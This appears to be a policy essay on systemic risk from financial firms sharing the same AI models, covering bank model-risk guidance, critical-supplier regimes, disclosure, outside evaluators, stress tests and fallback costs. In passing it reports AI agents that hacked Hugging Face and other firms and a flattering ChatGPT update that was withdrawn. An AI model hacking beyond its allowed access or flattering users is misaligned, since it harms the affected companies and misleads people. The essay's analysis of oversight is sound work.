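Portfolio insurance shows that shared behaviour can do damage even when everyone understands it. Opacity makes a shared flaw harder to find before it does harm, because developers cannot reliably detect it by inspecting the model's weights. They have to learn much of its extent from failures.

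Suppose one of the 100 firms reports a serious error. Past experience suggests a 50% chance that the cause is a flaw in the model they all share rather than something peculiar to that firm. Unless the developer can trace the error, the other 99 firms must decide whether to stop using the model based only on that probability. If the next firm to check its work finds the same error, the chance that the flaw is shared rises to about 99%, because an unrelated cause would have only a 1-in-100 chance of producing the same error there. The remaining firms then know enough to decide, but only because a second firm has already made the error.

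Tools that look inside models help somewhat. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' activations instead of relying on their written answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13% to 9%. The drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The researchers also trained a detector for shared errors. On familiar kinds of question, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar data the figure was only about 65%, which matters because a hidden flaw is likely to involve a situation that nobody has studied.

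Another of their checks looks for contradictions, so it works without inspecting the models or knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both "40 is less than 50" and "40 is more than 50" must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But the check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system, have ranked the features of AI that could raise systemic risk. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list them in this order:

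1. Difficulty of monitoring
2. Concentration and barriers to new providers
3. Model uniformity
4. Overreliance and excessive trust
5. Speed
6. Opacity and concealment
7. Malicious uses
8. Hallucinations and misinformation
9. Dependence on past data
10. Untested legal status
11. Complexity that makes AI inscrutable

The ranking is based on how many of five sources of systemic risk each feature contributes to, though the report's summary calls it an order of importance. The sources include common exposures, borrowing and a lack of substitutes. Difficulty of monitoring contributes to all five, concentration and model uniformity to four each, and inscrutability to only one. Cecchetti and colleagues did not rank the features by severity, and they note that a feature that contributes to fewer sources could be more dangerous than one that contributes to more.

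Inscrutability's last-place ranking is therefore weak evidence that opacity matters little. The top item covers developers who lack an accurate picture of their own systems and authorities who cannot tell whether a system follows the rules. Both problems come largely from opacity. The sixth item, despite its name, is mainly about people who hide information or use AI without permission.

Cecchetti and colleagues link inscrutability to the danger of a run, in which users discover a flaw and react abruptly. If a hundred banks dropped the same model on one day, they could quickly use up other providers' spare capacity.

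## How regulators could tie reliance to evidence of safety

A bank that plans to switch to another AI provider in an emergency does not know how many other banks have the same plan. Regulators can find out by asking all of them. Regulators can also expect banks to show that a model is good enough for a job before they depend on it. American regulators have asked banks to do this for statistical models since 2011, but in 2026 they left generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, outside their guidance.

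### What American regulators expect of bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to estimate possible losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017 with some changes.

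The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* centres on "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the incentive, skill and influence to find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers should not have built the model. They check its design and data before the bank uses it, and afterwards keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Banks should review every model at least once a year and validate any material change.

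When a model is hard to validate, for instance because there is too little data, the bank should tell its senior managers and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. If reviewers find significant faults, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the faults are fixed. A bank that buys a model and cannot see the code should test how the output responds to small changes in the input, and compare the model with others. It should also have a plan in case the model becomes unavailable.

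Most of this would suit a frontier model well, but the guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition clearly covers software that gives each borrower a credit score, but may not cover software that summarises a borrower's annual report, even if the loan officer relies on it just as heavily. Although the regulators wanted rigorous controls on such tools too, they left these tools outside the guidance.

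On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still covers simpler kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's earlier threshold was $1 billion. The section on suppliers no longer mentions a plan for losing a supplier's model.

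The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management still apply to banks' use of generative AI, and that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that supervisors have already asked banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. But the revised guidance contains no specific method for validating a model that summarises loan files.

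Commentators disagree about the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in the same publication, objects that bankers must now sort out the risks themselves. Both are probably right, but the pace of change is a better reason to leave out technical details than to leave out general principles. Britain's 2023 model-risk principles apply to any technology and include factors relevant to AI, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

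### Suppliers that many firms depend on

A bank can test a model, but it usually cannot make the developer keep a spare data centre. European regulators have more leverage over suppliers and good reason to use it. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures that financial firms reported, according to the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

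The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets three EU financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms need it for essential work and would struggle to replace it. The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

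That may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, though they set no date. Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, who can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. However, regulators' control over American cloud companies could be limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries, according to Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). The same problem could arise with American AI developers.

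In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial sector, usually on regulators' advice. The first four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which regulators began overseeing jointly on 13 July 2026 (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). Regulators can now make them run scenario tests, report incidents in stages and submit to reviews by outside experts (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). In January a committee of MPs had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI providers too by the end of the year. The Bank of England replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. It added that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk,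 but that the risk could grow quickly.

Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing their own suppliers. They already apply to AI indirectly, since banks can buy access to models such as Claude through the big cloud companies. But they are mainly about keeping services running. The FCA states that British oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides. A supplier could meet that standard even if its model misread one in ten loan files, as long as the model never went down.

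The EU's AI Act has almost the opposite gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss a smaller system embedded in critical infrastructure while covering a huge one that few people depend on. The EU does have power over developers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

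Regulators therefore assess who depends on a supplier under one set of rules and what a model can do under another. They would need to combine the two assessments to judge the danger of a faulty lending model.

### Borrowing from the bank rules of the 2010s

In *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026), Mendonca and Baily propose adapting the rules governments wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Mendonca is a former McKinsey partner, and Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the business market for large language models.

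After 2008, regulators identified the banks whose failure would do the most damage and made them hold enough capital and long-term debt to absorb their own losses. Mendonca and Baily want regulators to identify critical AI providers, cloud platforms and chipmakers in the same way. An AI provider would have to show that it has backup systems and that customers could replace it, instead of holding extra capital. Financial firms would face limits on how much they depend on one provider, much as banks face limits on lending to one borrower. These firms would also have to show that they could absorb shocks such as a cloud company's failure or a break in the chip supply.

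The comparison with capital is weaker than it looks, because capital absorbs losses from any cause, while a backup data centre helps only when the first one stops. It doesn't help when the model they both run is faulty.

Limits on how much a company can depend on one AI provider protect better against outages than against hidden flaws. Suppose 50 banks buy AI only from one provider and another 50 buy only from a second. An outage at the first provider stops all the AI-dependent work at half the banks. If a rule makes every bank split its work equally between the two, the same outage stops half the work at all 100. The total loss is the same, but each bank can use the other provider for its most urgent tasks. However, a hidden flaw in one provider's model would then reach every bank instead of only half.

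Mendonca and Baily think the financial risk is manageable and worry more about lost jobs. Much depends on whether regulators act in time, and to do so they need to know who relies on which AI systems.

### What companies disclose

Annual reports are little help. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none, with an uncertainty range of 54% to 70%.

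The companies that mentioned AI risks focused on a few, such as discrimination, cyberattacks and fraud. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies were no more likely to mention a risk when experts considered them especially responsible for dealing with it.

These figures are weak evidence about safety, because what a company writes about a risk may not match what it does about it. They also leave out developers that were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. But they show that outsiders cannot learn much from voluntary disclosure, even as AI use grows. Saeri and colleagues cite official figures showing that 33% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in January 2026, and 42% did in August.

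Compulsory disclosure can change what companies do. According to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite, British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report the figures. Emissions are easier to report than AI risks because they are measured in tonnes. With no such unit for AI risks, companies could comply with a few vague paragraphs. A company would find it harder to fudge a figure for the output it would lose without its AI systems, especially if it had to switch them off to measure the loss.

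### Letting outsiders examine the models

Regulators also need evidence about the models themselves, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

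OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The bank regulators' idea of effective challenge is a useful test of these arrangements. The evaluators have the skill, and their access makes their work much better informed than an outsider's. Their incentives are less certain, because they work at the company's invitation, and OpenAI had reportedly discussed buying Goodfire. Their influence is weakest. A bank examiner's findings can lead to a legal order, but an evaluator can usually only publish, and the company has some say over what readers see.

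METR's earlier work offers one way to make redactions and revisions less worrying. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see whether a change in Anthropic's report had changed METR's opinion.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, which came out in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights several changes. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of whether models can automate research could no longer distinguish between models, because their scores were too near the top. Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed a gap in a safety classifier for eleven months.

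Supervisors need information like that last admission, which Anthropic volunteered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. A regulator should not have to assume this. These reports also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a bank would learn little from them about how often a model leaves notes out of summaries.

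The White House has set a timetable for outside audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and their effect will depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

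### A stress test with three scenarios

A stress test could combine what firms know about their own work with what regulators can learn about AI providers. The Bank of England is already adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial system. A fuller exercise might, for example, test 20 insurers that use the same model to settle claims.

| Scenario | What each insurer reports | Result that would require a fallback |
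|---|---|---|
| The provider is down for a day | Which services stop, and how much work staff complete without the model | An urgent service stays down past its time limit |
| The model disappears for three weeks | The daily backlog, the planned replacement and the capacity reserved for it | The backlog passes its limit, or the replacement exists only on paper |
| Someone finds a hidden flaw in a model still in use | Days needed to detect the flaw and to stop using the model, and the loss in the meantime | The loss passes its limit, or the insurer cannot afford to stop |

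Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, of which 100 are urgent. Its staff can settle up to 1,200 a day with the model and 600 without it. For the one-day scenario, the insurer switches the model off, and staff settle all the urgent claims and 500 others. The remaining 400 take two days to clear once the model is back, and the insurer passes.

A three-week withdrawal is a realistic test, since Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly that long in June 2026. The backlog now grows by 400 claims a day and reaches 8,400 after 21 days. Clearing it would take another 42 days. If the regulator allows a backlog of 5,000, the insurer breaks the limit on day 13. The insurer needs a fallback, but the fallback does not have to handle all of the model's work. Enough trained staff to settle 762 claims a day would keep the backlog just within the limit.

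The insurer might prefer to rent another provider's model. Suppose all 20 insurers name the same backup provider, and each would need 5% of that provider's total capacity. If only 30% is spare, the provider can help only six of them. Each plan looks sound by itself, so only a regulator that has all 20 plans can see the shortfall. The trade body UK Finance makes the related point that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. The regulator should therefore count a backup only if the provider has reserved the capacity.

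For the hidden flaw, the regulator could ask someone at the insurer to slip known errors into the model's output without telling the staff who check it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by showing them images of fake weapons. Suppose the flaw makes the model wrongly approve one claim in 200, at a cost of €2,000 each. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, it would lose €10,000 a day from five errors.

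If staff recheck 20 claims a day, they will find an error about every ten days. Suppose they suspect a common cause only after seeing three errors, and then take five more days to stop using the model. The insurer loses about €350,000, which is more than it is allowed if its limit is €200,000. Rechecking 50 claims a day would cut the average detection time from 30 days to 12 and the loss to about €170,000.

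More checking can help an insurer find the flaw, but the insurer then has to stop using the model, which puts it in the same position as in the three-week scenario. The regulator should assume that the other 19 insurers will stop on the same day. The backup also has to be free of the flaw, which the insurer can check by testing it on the claims that the first model got wrong.

Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of. But a firm that misses errors its own managers planted has little reason to think it would notice unexpected ones.

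### Whether to require an explanation or a test record

The 2011 guidance called for banks to document a model's theory and logic. The 2026 version says this is impractical for some models and suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. Comparisons between frontier AI models need care because different developers' models often make the same mistakes. The FDIC had already warned that a close match with another model could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

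Regulators could settle much of this dispute by making the evidence they require depend on the cost of an error. Let n be the number of checked results without an error, N the number of decisions a day, c the cost of one error and L the average daily loss that the firm can bear. By the rule of three, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so a cautious rule is

N × c × 3/n ≤ L, or N ≤ n × L ÷ (3 × c).

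The amount of work a firm may give the model then grows in proportion to the evidence. In the insurer example, with c at €2,000 and L at €10,000, the firm may let the model decide 100 claims a day after 60 clean results and all 1,000 after 600 clean results.

Now suppose a single error could cost €100 million, as it might at a company that clears payments between banks. For 1,000 decisions a day, the rule requires 30 million clean results. Even a low average loss would not protect a firm that one error could ruin, so no practical amount of testing would be enough. The firm would have to limit what the model can do, have people or ordinary software check every decision, or wait until someone can explain the model well enough to rule out such errors.

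This is better than requiring an explanation for every use of AI or for none. A hospital that uses AI to book appointments would need only a decent test record. The rule still depends on tests that resemble real use. When many firms share a model, a regulator would also have to set a lower L for each one, because their losses could come on the same day.

### Whether supervision favours the largest providers

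Supervision costs small companies a larger share of their sales. If an audit costs €5 million a year, a developer with €10 billion in sales spends 0.05% of that on it, while one with €50 million spends 10%. The smaller developer may decide not to sell to banks. That would make the market more concentrated, which regulators want to prevent.

Designating suppliers by how much firms depend on them avoids some of this, because a small developer has few customers and stays outside the regime. But banks may treat designation as a seal of approval, although the FCA stresses that it is not the same as authorisation. An official quoted by Business Quarter said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the EU regime. This suggests they see an advantage in it, though they may expect to be designated anyway.

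The EU's first list is only a year old, so there is little evidence either way. Regulators could reduce the danger by charging fees in proportion to sales and by publishing their tests, so that a small developer can show how its model performs without paying for its own audit.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Fallbacks can easily cost more than they save. Suppose an insurer spends €2 million a year to keep extra claims staff. A three-week withdrawal of its AI system would cost it €30 million without them and €6 million with them. The staff would save €24 million in such a withdrawal, so they are worth paying for only if the yearly chance of one is more than one in 12.

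The insurer's calculation leaves out its customers' losses. If late payments would cost hospitals and policyholders another €24 million that the staff could prevent, the fallback is worth having for society once the chance of needing it reaches one in 24. If the true chance lies between that and the insurer's own break-even point, a sensible insurer will do without the staff even though society would be better off with them. This is the best argument for requiring a fallback by law, though it applies much less to a firm whose failure would mainly harm itself.

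Nobody can confidently estimate the chance of a large withdrawal, because there have been so few. Regulators should therefore start with cheap fallbacks, such as an older model that staff already know or a few days a year of practice without AI. Some regulators are already pressing for backup suppliers elsewhere in finance. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators and chief risk officers see dependence on a few technology companies as an obstacle to resilience.

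### Whether rules can keep up with new models

The British regime shows how slow lawmaking can be. Parliament created the powers over critical suppliers in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came in July 2026. AI developers released several generations of models in that time. A rule that named a particular technology in 2023 would probably have been out of date before regulators used it, but a rule about how long a payment service may be down would still make sense.

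Updates are a more serious problem. If n went back to zero with every release, a firm would have to cut the model's work sharply every few months. A partial answer, from the 2011 guidance, is to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes.

The insurer could, for example, run 10,000 past claims whose correct outcome it already knows through both the old and new versions. If the two disagree on only 100, staff can concentrate on those. For the other 9,900, the old version's record still applies. This works well for yes-or-no decisions but poorly for written summaries, since two versions will almost never use the same words and someone has to judge whether a difference matters.

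Firms can do this only if the old version remains available. Regulators could require a critical provider to give notice of each update and keep the previous version running for, say, six months. Customers could also return to the old version if an update went wrong, as ChatGPT's users did when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. The provider would have to set aside computing capacity for the older model, and the rule would need an exception for urgent security repairs, which cannot be delayed until every customer finishes testing.
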